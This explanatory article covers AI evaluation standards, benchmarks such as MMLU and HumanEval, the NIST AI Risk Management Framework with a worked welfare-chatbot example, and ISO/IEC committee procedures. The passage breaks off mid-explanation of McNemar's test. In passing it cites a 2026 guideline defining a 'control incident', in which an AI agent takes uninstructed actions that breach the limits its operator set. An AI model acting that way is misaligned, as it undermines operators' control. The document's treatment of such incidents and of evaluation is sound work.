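# Technical standards and benchmarks for evaluating AI systems, and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

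## Standards, benchmarks and risk frameworks, and who makes them

Companies, public authorities and researchers test AI systems to find out what the systems can do, how often they fail and whether a new version improves on an old one. Reading the code does not answer these questions, because the behaviour of a modern AI system depends on millions or billions of numerical values adjusted during training, and nobody can reliably work out from those values how the system will handle a given request. Evaluators therefore run the system on chosen tasks, score its outputs, and compare the scores with those of other systems or people.

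The methods for evaluating AI systems come from two traditions. Machine-learning researchers have long shared test sets so that they can compare rival programs on the same problems. MNIST, a famous test set from the 1990s, consists of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Engineers have standards committees, in which manufacturers, laboratories and public bodies agree in writing on how to measure something, so that results from different laboratories can be compared. These committees now write documents about AI too, and governments have added advice and laws. The resulting vocabulary is confusing, partly because people in the field use "standard" loosely for almost anything in wide use.

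### The terms

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets definitions, requirements or test methods for repeated use. For example, ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard published in 2022, defines AI terms. Standards bodies have rules on who may take part, how drafts circulate and how members settle objections. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it.

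A guideline is advice. A recent example is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA. It is mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents, which are systems that act on their own in pursuit of a goal. Its ten voluntary practices include limiting an agent's access to what its task needs, building a means of stopping it quickly, and notifying the government of incidents. The agencies also define terms such as "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set.

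A standard could contain the same sentences, but it would be produced differently. Three agencies wrote this text and can rewrite it, whereas the text of a standard has to pass through its committee's procedure for reaching agreement. Inviting public comment is not equivalent to that procedure. NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guideline for measuring "uplift" (how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task, compared with, e.g., an internet search), but the agency will decide for itself what to do with the comments.

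A risk-management framework is a scheme for deciding who in an organisation is responsible for risk, which harms to look for, what to measure and when to act. The best-known American example is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and sets no pass marks, so two organisations can both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same system.

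A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. OpenAI's HumanEval benchmark, released in 2021, consists of 164 small programming problems, each with automatic checks that a correct program will pass.

The metric is the rule that turns a system's outputs into a number, and the choice of metric can determine which system looks better. Suppose two programs screen 100 job applicants, 20 of whom are well qualified. Program A shortlists 10 people, 9 of them qualified, and Program B shortlists 40, 18 of them qualified. Precision, a common metric, is the share of the shortlist that is qualified, which is 90% for A and 45% for B. Recall, another metric, is the share of qualified applicants who reach the shortlist, which is 45% for A and 90% for B. Accuracy, the share of all 100 decisions that are right, is 88% for A and 76% for B. An employer who is most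 worried about missing a strong candidate should care about recall, and one with little time for interviews should care about precision. *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, treats this choice as a matter of the employer's business objectives.

A law binds people who never agreed to it, and an authority can enforce it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes most software for screening job applicants as high-risk and requires its providers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act gives no figure or metric, which is one reason European legislators wanted standards to go with it. A law can also call for voluntary guidance, as the US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (mostly codified in chapter 119 of title 15 of the U.S. Code) did when it directed NIST to develop a risk-management framework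 that companies are free to ignore.

### Standards for an organisation and standards for a test

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", which is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, records and internal audits through which an organisation governs its work with AI. An auditor who assesses a company against the standard checks whether these procedures exist and whether staff follow them. The audit does not measure how often the company's chatbot gives a wrong answer.

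Documents such as ISO/IEC TS 4213 address that kind of question. This 2022 technical specification covers how to measure the performance of classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories), including how to choose and calculate metrics and what conditions make a comparison fair. ISO and IEC can publish a technical specification when a subject is still too unsettled for a full standard. A laboratory can apply TS 4213 to a program without knowing anything about how the firm that wrote it is managed.

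Confusing a management certificate with a test result can mislead a buyer. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows a hospital that the manufacturer of a diagnostic program has procedures for managing its AI, but not how accurate the program is. A good result in a well-run test is evidence about the version tested, but it doesn't reveal much about how carefully the manufacturer will handle the next version. Neither document establishes how accurate a diagnostic program must be before a hospital should use it.

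### Common use does not make a standard

In September 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, or MMLU, a collection of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. A system picks one of four answers to each question, and its score is the share it gets right, so guessing yields about 25%. For several years AI companies quoted an MMLU score in the announcement of almost every large language model (the type of system behind chatbots), but this wide use did not make MMLU a standard.

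No standards body has adopted MMLU, so nobody has had the authority to fix how developers put the questions to a system, and developers could honestly report different scores for the same model. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it gave an MMLU score of 90.0%, using a procedure that drew on 32 sampled answers to each question. With the more usual procedure of showing the model five worked examples first, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. Nor could anyone withdraw a faulty edition. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6.5% of the questions contained errors, and they published a corrected subset, but the original stayed in circulation.

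The distinction between a benchmark and a standard matters, even though MMLU probably influenced the development of language models more than any document from a standards committee. A standard provides an agreed text that rules and contracts can cite. Adobe introduced the PDF format in 1993, and people exchanged PDF files for fifteen years before ISO published the specification as ISO 32000 in 2008. The files hardly changed that year, but control of the specification passed from Adobe to a committee, and governments and archives that wrote "PDF" into their rules could now refer to a text that no single firm could alter. A contract that requires "90% on MMLU" has no such text to cite, so the parties would have to write down the procedure themselves.

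Guidance for professional evaluators calls for them to justify using a public benchmark. The International Network recommends that they survey the available benchmarks, record what they expect each one to measure, and inspect the questions by hand where they can. They should also check whether a benchmark is "saturated", meaning that the best systems all score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. The Network counts earlier published results on the same benchmark as a practical advantage, since they put a new score in context. Evaluators still need to show that even a widely used benchmark suits their purpose.

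### The makers

NIST is a measurement agency within the US Department of Commerce and does not regulate AI companies. It publishes frameworks and guidelines, tests AI systems and builds benchmarks. In slides dated 27 March for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) described plans for a guideline on how forensic examiners should assess deepfakes, with a companion benchmark for the tools they use. The agency relies largely on others to develop AI standards. Its staff and outside contributors prepare early texts, which NIST calls "zero drafts", and these then enter a standardisation process led by the private sector.

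The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly run SC 42, the main international committee on AI standards. Its members are national standards bodies, and it produced all three of the ISO/IEC documents on AI described above. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, also writes AI standards, including one from 2021 on the transparency of autonomous systems. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC, two standards organisations whose members are also national bodies, are writing standards to support the AI Act at the European Commission's request.

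Most benchmarks come from consortia, academic groups and AI companies rather than standards bodies. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and universities, runs the MLPerf benchmarks, which measure how fast computers train and run AI models, and AILuminate, which measures how often chatbots give hazardous answers. It maintains its benchmarks and publishes rules for running them, so it resembles a standards body more than most benchmark makers do. Academic groups produced MMLU and many of the other public benchmarks. AI companies also write their own, as OpenAI did with HumanEval, and a company can then write a test, run its own model on it and score the results. Those scores may still be accurate, but outsiders have a reason to want the tasks and scoring code made public.

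The International Network, whose guide for evaluators appears above, connects government evaluators from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now has a different name. It concentrates on the science of evaluation and writes guidance that it has no power to impose.

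### New names at NIST

The United States has also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute. In June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to reform the US AI Safety Institute, NIST's centre for testing advanced AI, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre stayed inside NIST. It was to be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems, according to slides from that month (NIST, 2025). SSTI, an American non-profit that follows science and technology policy, reported that the centre's priorities had also changed. The new priorities included guidelines for measuring the security of AI systems, help for industry with voluntary standards, and voluntary agreements with developers.

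NIST's consortium, a group of more than 280 organisations that work with the agency on AI measurement, kept its old title for almost another year. NIST (2026) renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in a notice published on 29 May 2026 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal (91 FR 32007). In NIST's founding notice of November 2023, the consortium's purpose was to find techniques and metrics that promote the "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". The 2026 notice keeps most of that sentence but changes the ending to "the development and use of AI".

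It is harder to judge how much the work itself has changed. NIST announced a new focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, but one of the six task groups supports a toolkit for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. NIST is also restarting a task group on chemical and biological security from the old consortium.

The third change came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's page for the centre still lists guidelines, voluntary standards and voluntary agreements first among its tasks, much as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

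The order left legal definitions unchanged. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that "super intelligence" in the order covers whatever already counts as artificial intelligence under section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code. That section describes a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. This description seems to include spam filters. In the AI industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses people in nearly every field. A federal guideline that mentions "SI" does not necessarily concern such a system.

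Existing statutes, regulations and contracts also keep their wording. Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name?*, notes that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence, but only Congress could enact one. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), notes that it could complicate matters if federal terms diverge from those in international standards and state laws. California's governor has already ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". By 30 September, NIST had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence*, but the AI Risk Management Framework was still listed under its original name, among the first entries on that page.

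## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its demand for measurement

NIST developed the framework that Congress had called for through a formal request for information, three workshops and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is meant for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, whatever its size or sector. That breadth is one reason the text contains so few specifics.

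The core of the framework is a list of 72 outcomes under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each outcome is a sentence or two long. Map 1.5, for example, is that the organisation has decided and documented how much risk it will tolerate. NIST lets organisations pick the outcomes that suit them and work on the functions in any order, although it expects most to set up Govern first and then turn to Map. Measure is the longest function, with 22 outcomes. A companion Playbook suggests actions for achieving each of the 72 outcomes.

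### Risk as probability and harm

NIST defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, a definition it adapted from ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management. The consequences can fall on individuals, communities, society or the environment as well as on the organisation, so a firm that counts only its own legal bills and lost sales leaves out much of the risk. NIST gives no formula for combining probability with consequences, but analysts often multiply them.

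An invented example shows how this definition can lead to different priorities from an ordinary accuracy score. Suppose a city wants a chatbot to advise residents on whether they qualify for welfare benefits. In one conversation in 50, the chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for an office, and somebody loses $10 on a wasted journey. In one conversation in 1,000, it tells a family that qualifies for $3,000 of support not to apply, and the family believes it. The expected loss per conversation is 20 cents from wrong hours and $3 from wrong advice, so the rarer error carries 15 times the risk. Engineers guided by an accuracy score that counts all wrong answers equally would fix the opening hours first.

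### Govern and Map

Under Govern, an organisation settles who is responsible for what and maintains these arrangements throughout the other three functions. The city would make an inventory of the AI systems it already runs, work out which laws apply, train its staff and have senior officials take responsibility for decisions about risk. Since it will probably buy the chatbot from a supplier, it also needs a policy on suppliers and a plan for when the supplier's system fails. NIST also includes a procedure for retiring a system safely, which the city would want in place before residents depend on the chatbot.

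In the Map function, which establishes context, the city writes down what the chatbot is for, who will use it, what information it is likely to lack (e.g., a rule that changed last month) and how staff will oversee it. The city then estimates the likelihood and size of each possible harm, drawing on incidents with similar systems and the views of people outside the project. NIST also places the decision about risk tolerance in Map. Suppose the city decides that the chatbot may wrongly turn away at most 2% of the eligible households that consult it.

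Benchmark scores can first be used at this stage, because NIST wants organisations to compare a system's capabilities, benefits and costs with "appropriate benchmarks". The phrase could also cover other reference points, such as the error rate of the city's own caseworkers. Three suppliers might offer chatbots built on different language models, each with a published score on a test of general knowledge. The scores could help the city drop a weak model from its shortlist, but they would not show whether any of the models can apply this year's housing rules to a family with irregular income.

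The Map function ends with an initial decision on whether to go ahead. The city might conclude that an ordinary web questionnaire would serve residents just as well, in which case it would not need to build or measure a chatbot.

### Measure

The function begins with the choice of metrics. NIST tells organisations to start with the most significant risks found under Map, and to document any risk that they will not or cannot measure. Without that record, a reader who sees only good scores cannot tell what the testers left out. The city might record that it has no way to count the residents who give up on benefits after a confusing answer. NIST also wants people who did not build the system to take part in regular assessments. How far an organisation consults users and affected communities depends on its risk tolerance.

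The next 13 outcomes concern the evaluation itself. Under some of them, organisations should document their test sets and metrics, test under conditions similar to actual use, recruit representative participants for any human study, and monitor the system in operation. Most of the others cover the trustworthiness characteristics, the seven properties NIST uses to describe a trustworthy system. One covers the environmental impact of training and running AI models.

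The wording of these outcomes varies in strength. For validity, reliability and safety, an organisation has to demonstrate that the system has these properties. Safety is the most directly tied to risk tolerance, because the organisation has to show that the remaining risk does not exceed what it decided to tolerate. For security, privacy and fairness, it only has to examine or evaluate them and document what it finds. Under a literal reading, an organisation could achieve the fairness outcome even if the system performed very badly on fairness, provided it documented the result.

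To test the two chatbots left on its shortlist, the city describes 1,000 imaginary households and asks experienced caseworkers to agree on the right answer for each. In this test set, 400 households qualify for a benefit and 600 do not.

| | Correct answers, of 1,000 | Eligible households turned away, of 400 | Ineligible households told to apply, of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 950 (95%) | 40 (10%) | 10 (1.7%) |
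| Chatbot B | 930 (93%) | 8 (2%) | 62 (10.3%) |

Chatbot A is more accurate, but it turns away five times as many eligible households as Chatbot B. The limit the city set under Map rules out Chatbot A, and Chatbot B only just meets it. But if the city chooses B, caseworkers will have to process more applications that have no chance of approval.

NIST asks for measures of uncertainty alongside test results. With eight errors in 400, the usual 95% confidence interval for Chatbot B's error rate runs from about 1% to 4%, so the true rate could plausibly be twice the city's limit. A larger test would narrow the range, but the city would still have to decide whether its limit applies to the best estimate or to the upper end of the range. The framework contains no rule on this.

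The average can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose 80 of the 400 eligible households wrote in Spanish, and six of the eight errors involved those households. The error rate is then 7.5% for them and 0.6% for the rest. The city should document this difference under fairness, but it set its 2% limit for all eligible households together, so the limit can't be used to decide whether the difference is acceptable.

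After the initial evaluation, organisations have to track risks over time. Benefit rules change, so a chatbot answer that was correct in January may be wrong in April. NIST wants organisations to give users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against outcomes, and to feed those reports into their evaluation metrics. It also asks them to consider how to track risks for which no metric exists yet. For example, the city could interview some of the residents who used the chatbot and never applied.

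In the last part of Measure, an organization checks how well its measurements work. The city might ask caseworkers whether the imaginary households resemble the people they meet, and have them review a sample of real conversations. If the test predicted that the chatbot would turn away 2% of eligible households and the sample suggests 6%, the city should fix the test before relying on another score.

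Version 1.0 offers little help with designing such a test. NIST has since drafted a separate document, the TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation), and took public comments on it until 6 October 2026. The draft describes a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments around their own objectives instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private body that coordinates US standards work.

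### Why risk is hard to measure

The framework calls for extensive measurement, but NIST acknowledges that experts have not agreed on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness. It warns that a metric can be too simple, that people can game it or rely on it in unexpected ways, and that it may reflect the concerns of the institution that developed it more than the harm in question. For example, a city department under pressure to shorten its queues might count every chatbot conversation that ends without a call to a caseworker as a success, which would give a high score to a chatbot that wrongly discourages people.

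Laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The city's imaginary households state their income clearly, whereas a real resident might type "I do some cleaning when there's work". The timing of a test also matters, because some risks stay hidden early on and grow as a system changes. The firm that developed the underlying model and the city that deploys it may see different risks, since the firm often doesn't know how its customers will use the model.

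Suppliers may also make risk harder to measure by using metrics that do not match the city's or by not disclosing how they measured it. Even with full disclosure, the system may be too opaque for anyone to work out why it gave a wrong answer and therefore predict when it will give another.

NIST also wants a human baseline for systems that assist or replace people. If the city's caseworkers wrongly turn away 5% of eligible households, a chatbot that turns away 2% might be an improvement. But NIST notes that such comparisons are hard to make systematically, because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. For example, a caseworker can repeat a question if she suspects that an applicant has misunderstood it, but a test that uses written household descriptions doesn't measure that ability.

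NIST states that a failure to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low, so an organisation cannot assume that an unmeasured risk is small. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to the large models behind chatbots. They tell developers to track important risks, such as an attacker tampering with training data, even if nobody can measure them yet.

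### Manage

Under Manage, the organisation first decides whether the system achieves its purpose and should go into use, and then what to do about the risks it has found. NIST lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting a risk among the possible responses. The city could mitigate the risk of wrong refusals by preventing the chatbot from telling anyone that they do not qualify, and having it pass doubtful cases to a caseworker. It could avoid the worse risk to Spanish speakers by launching in English only, but those residents would then get no help from the chatbot. A contract that makes the supplier pay for errors would transfer some of the financial risk, but would not undo the harm to a family that had missed a month's rent.

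The city also has to weigh options without AI, such as the web questionnaire or two more caseworkers. If it launches the chatbot, it should document the remaining risks, give somebody the authority and means to switch it off, monitor the supplier's model, and tell affected residents about errors. The test results help with several of these decisions. They ruled out Chatbot A and revealed a problem with Spanish that staff might otherwise have discovered from complaints. But no test could establish that turning away 2% of eligible households is acceptable, or that those households should lose out so that everyone else has shorter queues.

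### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

NIST deliberately leaves others to judge how much risk is acceptable. It defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives, and says the acceptable level depends heavily on the context and use. Organisations should follow any limits already set by laws, regulators or professional bodies, and define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves where none exist. NIST concedes that in some contexts people may not yet be able to specify a tolerance, and that a risk-management framework may not be readily applicable there. It also advises against trying to eliminate risk entirely, since this can divert resources from more serious risks.

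This lets a careless organisation set a lax standard. A second city could decide to tolerate wrongly turning away 20% of eligible households, document the decision, and follow the framework as faithfully as the first. A third could run the test and then set its tolerance just above the score, because NIST allows organisations to perform the functions in any order. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) points out, in a comparison with ISO/IEC 42001, that nobody certifies the result. Almost any organisation that documents its decisions could therefore claim to follow the AI RMF.

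NIST would reply that acceptable risk depends on the use. If a museum's chatbot recommends the wrong gallery to 2% of visitors, hardly anyone will mind. The same error rate would be alarming in a program that calculates drug doses. Even among welfare benefits, wrongly refusing a family does more damage if the family can apply only once a year than if it can reapply the next week. A single pass mark for all AI systems would be too strict for some and dangerously lax for others.

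The reply explains why a framework for every sector has no universal thresholds, but not why organisations may keep their own thresholds private. NIST could have asked them to set a tolerance before testing and publish it, without choosing the number for them. The framework calls for "transparent" policies but does not include this request. A customer therefore learns very little from the claim alone that a company follows the AI RMF. If a city publishes its limit, the date it set that limit and the test results, residents have something specific to dispute.

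NIST comes close to setting a threshold when it advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely if severe harm is already occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage the risks sufficiently. Barrett and colleagues quote this advice and build on it by making risk-tolerance thresholds one of the minimum expectations for developers who use their guidance, but each developer still has to choose the thresholds.

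Industry regulators are better placed than NIST to be specific. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, has produced a framework for its examiners for evaluating how banks use AI. The framework, OCC (2026), includes definitions of risk tiers, which the agency calls illustrative.

### Profiles

NIST makes the framework more specific mainly through profiles, which adapt the four functions to a particular setting. A profile may cover one use, such as hiring, or a technology that many sectors share. An organisation can also write one profile of how it manages AI risk now and another of how it would like to, then plan how to close the gap. NIST prescribes no template, and outsiders can write profiles too. Barrett and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote one for developers of the most advanced general-purpose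 models.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists the Generative AI Profile, which the agency released on 26 July 2024. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, so the profile would apply to the welfare chatbot. According to Dhiman, the profile covers twelve risk areas that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests more than 200 actions, each tied to one of the four functions. One of the twelve is "confabulation", NIST's term for confidently stating false things. The profile would give the city a useful list of things to test and controls to consider, but it would not supply the 2% limit or a substitute for it.

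A profile for critical infrastructure is at a much earlier stage. Sheh and Stanley's short concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (7 April 2026), describes what NIST wants the profile to do. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists energy, water and transportation among the sectors. Operators in these sectors often need a system to behave the same way every time under the same conditions, lose performance gradually when something goes wrong, and end up in a safe state if it fails completely. An average benchmark score is poor evidence that a system has any of these properties.

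Sheh and Stanley give examples of features that could make AI systems more trustworthy. Operators of a plant-monitoring system would check whether conditions have moved outside the range in which someone has verified that the system works. For example, if engineers tested it on pumps running between 5°C and 40°C, a reading from a pump at 50°C should prompt a warning that the test results no longer apply. A system that predicts, for instance, whether a power grid will remain stable would come with performance guarantees that others can verify. They also want the profile to help operators state their requirements in terms that developers and suppliers can act on.

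The concept note contains no numerical limits and is more an invitation to contribute than a draft. On its *Concept Note* page, NIST invites operators, suppliers and others to join a "community of interest" and comment as the work proceeds. The final profile could still include firmer requirements than the general framework, because water system operators have more in common with each other than with a city's welfare department.

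### The revision

NIST had expected to complete a formal review of the framework, with outside input, no later than 2028. Before then, in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise version 1.0 and, according to NIST's summary, remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 NIST still described the revision as "in progress", and no public draft appears to have come out by early December. Version 1.0 remains available, and the plan for the critical infrastructure profile uses its trustworthiness characteristics.

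The instruction affects the three subjects unequally. Neither misinformation nor climate change appears by name in the 72 outcomes. The outcome closest to climate change concerns the environmental impact of AI models. Diversity, equity and inclusion do appear, in the heading of a Govern category that also calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about risk. That category is the most likely to be removed or substantially changed. Misinformation is more prominent in the Generative AI Profile, where "information integrity" is one of the twelve risk areas, but NIST's summary of the instruction mentions only the framework.

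The effect on the measurement of fairness is less clear. The outcome on fairness and bias uses none of the listed terms, so NIST could carry out the instruction and leave the outcome unchanged. It could also decide that the outcome is too close to "equity" and cut it. Under this outcome, the city running the welfare chatbot would document that Spanish speakers receive wrong refusals far more often. The city could run the same comparison without prompting from NIST, and anti-discrimination law might give it a reason to, but a supplier with no such reason might skip it. The version number will indicate the scale of the changes, since under NIST's rules only a major revision changes the first digit.

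### Whether following the framework reduces harm

NIST published version 1.0 without evidence that organisations that adopt the framework cause less harm. It left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work with others, and encouraged users to check periodically whether they were managing risk better. The framework lists nine benefits that users should expect, including clearer processes, better information sharing, a stronger culture of risk management and greater capacity for testing. All nine concern the organisation's knowledge and behaviour. The list does not include fewer wrong decisions or injuries, though these could plausibly follow.

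The case for the framework therefore rests mostly on the common-sense expectation that people who look for harms, measure them and make somebody responsible will catch more of them than people who do not. But NIST says that using the AI RMF will not by itself create the accountability, culture and incentives that effective risk management depends on.

Better evidence would be difficult to collect. Researchers could compare the incident records of organisations that use the framework with those of organisations that don't, but careful organisations are probably more likely to adopt it and might have had fewer incidents anyway. Thorough users may also detect and record more incidents, which would make them look worse. Nobody certifies adoption, so the researchers would first have to find out what each organisation had actually done. For the chatbot, they would need to know how many eligible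 households claimed their benefits before and after the launch, and how that change compared with the change in similar cities that introduced a chatbot without using the framework.

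## How technical standards for testing AI are written

NIST's framework leaves the design of tests to the organisations that use it. An organisation that wants an agreed method can look for one in the dozens of documents published by SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. The committee's experts draft measurement methods and national standards bodies vote on the text, but SC 42 does not run tests itself.

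### From proposal to publication

Each country has one vote in SC 42. Some national bodies are "participating members", which commit to working on drafts and voting, and the rest mostly observe. The procedure comes from the ISO/IEC Directives, which ISO and IEC revised in January 2026 so that both follow a single set of rules for the first time (ISO/IEC, 2026).

A national body, another committee or certain outside organisations can start a project by submitting a written proposal, usually with a first draft or at least an outline. The participating members normally have 12 weeks to vote, and two-thirds of those voting must be in favour. In a large committee, at least five supporters must also promise experts to do the work, so that the committee doesn't take on a popular project that nobody will write.

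The experts then write a working draft. Once they agree on it, the committee circulates it to its members for at least eight weeks of comments. The committee must respond to every comment, and further drafts can follow until the chair judges that the participating members agree. The chair can skip this comment stage if the experts already agree and skipping it would not make the text worse.

The next stage is the "enquiry", a 12-week vote open to all national bodies. At least two-thirds of the votes from participating members must be positive, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. Suppose 30 participating members and 10 other countries vote. If 21 participating members vote yes, the draft meets the first requirement with 70%. But if the other nine vote no, along with three of the 10 other countries, 12 of the 40 votes (30%) are negative and the draft fails. Abstentions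 and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

If the committee makes technical changes after a successful enquiry, the national bodies usually hold another six-week vote on a final draft. Nobody can change the technical content during this vote, so the committee saves any suggestions for the next review. Publication should follow a successful vote within six weeks. The committee must review a new standard within five years and then confirm, change or withdraw it. Each confirmation can last up to 12 years.

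By default, the voting and comment periods alone add up to 38 weeks. *Opplæringstrinn II*, a set of training slides from Norway's standards body, Standard Norge, gives a total of up to 36 months under earlier rules, or nine months by the shortest route. Under the 2026 rules, ISO/IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, although a committee can get one extension of up to a year.

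Committees can also publish documents with less authority than a full standard. A technical specification can go straight from a working draft to a single eight-week vote, in which two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve it. A technical report needs only a simple majority but cannot contain requirements or recommendations. From 22 December 2025 to 16 February 2026, ISO/IEC voted on one such report, TR 42106, an overview of benchmarking for the quality of AI systems.

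### Slow drafting and texts for sale

Critics often complain that standards committees work more slowly than AI develops. ISO and IEC published TS 4213, their specification for measuring how well classifiers perform, in October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They marked it for revision in May 2024, started work on a replacement that July, and registered the enquiry draft almost 23 months later, on 29 May 2026. The replacement will also cover regression (predicting a number), clustering (grouping similar items) and recommendation, but the list does not include free-text answers, the main output of a chatbot.

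Work on TS 42119-2, an overview of AI testing, has been slower. ISO/IEC registered the project in February 2022 and began consulting on a committee draft in December 2024. Several generations of language models came out in those 34 months.

Laboratories need stable definitions, and basic metrics such as precision and recall mean the same today as they did in 2022. Fixed standards are less suited to methods of testing chatbots and agents, which evaluators are still inventing. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) lists "trailing the technology" among the ways AI standards differ from many others. Makers of wireless devices need a shared standard before their products can communicate, but a company can sell a chatbot for years before anyone agrees on how to test it.

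Readers also have to pay for most of the texts. TS 4213, or ISO/IEC (2022), has 33 pages and costs €153 before tax from one Irish seller. Even the draft of its replacement, ISO/IEC (2026), costs at least €76.70 in Germany. These prices are trivial for a large manufacturer, but a journalist or a patients' group that wants to check whether a company followed the specification has to buy it, and probably several of the documents it refers to.

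The usual defence of charging for standards is that somebody has to pay for the work, and sales spread the cost among users. According to ISO/IEC, the Geneva offices of ISO and IEC get most of their money from national bodies' dues. Sales matter to them partly because many of those bodies rely on selling standards. Free access would therefore require governments or members to pay more, which seems a modest price for documents that outsiders need to check a company's claims.

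### What counts as consensus

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, which need not be unanimous but must be free of "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important group with an interest in the standard. The process must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

The committee's leaders decide whether a draft meets this definition. Suppose consumer representatives object at several meetings that a draft on testing chatbots includes no tests with children. If the leaders consider these representatives an important part of the interests concerned, they must try in good faith to resolve the dispute, but they can proceed if they fail. Otherwise, they can record the objection in the minutes and proceed. In either case, the objectors may appeal. If consensus is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the participating members can be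 enough to send the draft to the enquiry.

People who can attend meeting after meeting have an advantage in writing standards, and attendance is expensive. ISO/IEC include travel and experts' time in the total cost of a standard, and employers usually pay much of that cost. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that companies and consultancies supplied more than half the members of JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards.

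The rules contain some protection against domination by rich companies. Each country has one vote, even if a single firm supplies 20 of its experts, and national bodies are supposed to consider all domestic interests before settling their position. Committees should also offer remote access to meetings where they can. Outside organisations can become "liaisons", whose comments must get the same treatment as those of national bodies.

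These protections are stronger for the final votes than for the drafting. A multinational firm can have employees in several national delegations, and working groups write most of the text before the formal votes. Liaisons cannot vote, and they must be non-profit bodies with an international reach, so a tenants' association in one city would not qualify. The complaint that companies dominate the process therefore seems mostly right about who writes the first drafts, even though no company can vote a standard through on its own.

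### What the testing standards contain

The main SC 42 documents on testing differ in how closely they prescribe a method, and none sets a pass mark for AI systems in general.

| Document | Status | What it gives a tester |
|---|---|---|
| TS 4213 | Published 2022; replacement at the enquiry stage in 2026 | Methods for measuring and comparing classifiers |
| TR 24029-1 | Published 2021 | An overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks |
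| 24029-2 | Published 2023 | A methodology for proving robustness mathematically |
| 25059 | Published 2023 | A list of quality properties, with no test procedure |
| TS 42119-2 | Draft for the final vote in 2025 | An overview of testing techniques and when to use them |

TS 4213 is the closest to a laboratory manual. Its conditions for a fair comparison include keeping test data out of the training data. As with the shortlists of job applicants, the choice of metric can change the result. Suppose a program sorts 900 invoices and 100 complaints, and recognises every invoice but only half the complaints. It sorts 95% of the 1,000 letters correctly, but its average success rate across the two types is 75%. Both figures are accurate, so a reader needs to know which one the tester chose.

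The specification also covers significance tests, which show how easily chance could have produced a difference between two programs. Suppose programs A and B read the same 1,000 X-rays, and A gets 15 more of them right. McNemar's test, a common choice for such paired results, uses only the X-rays on which exactly one program was right. If A alone was right on *b* X-rays and B alone on *c*, the test statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

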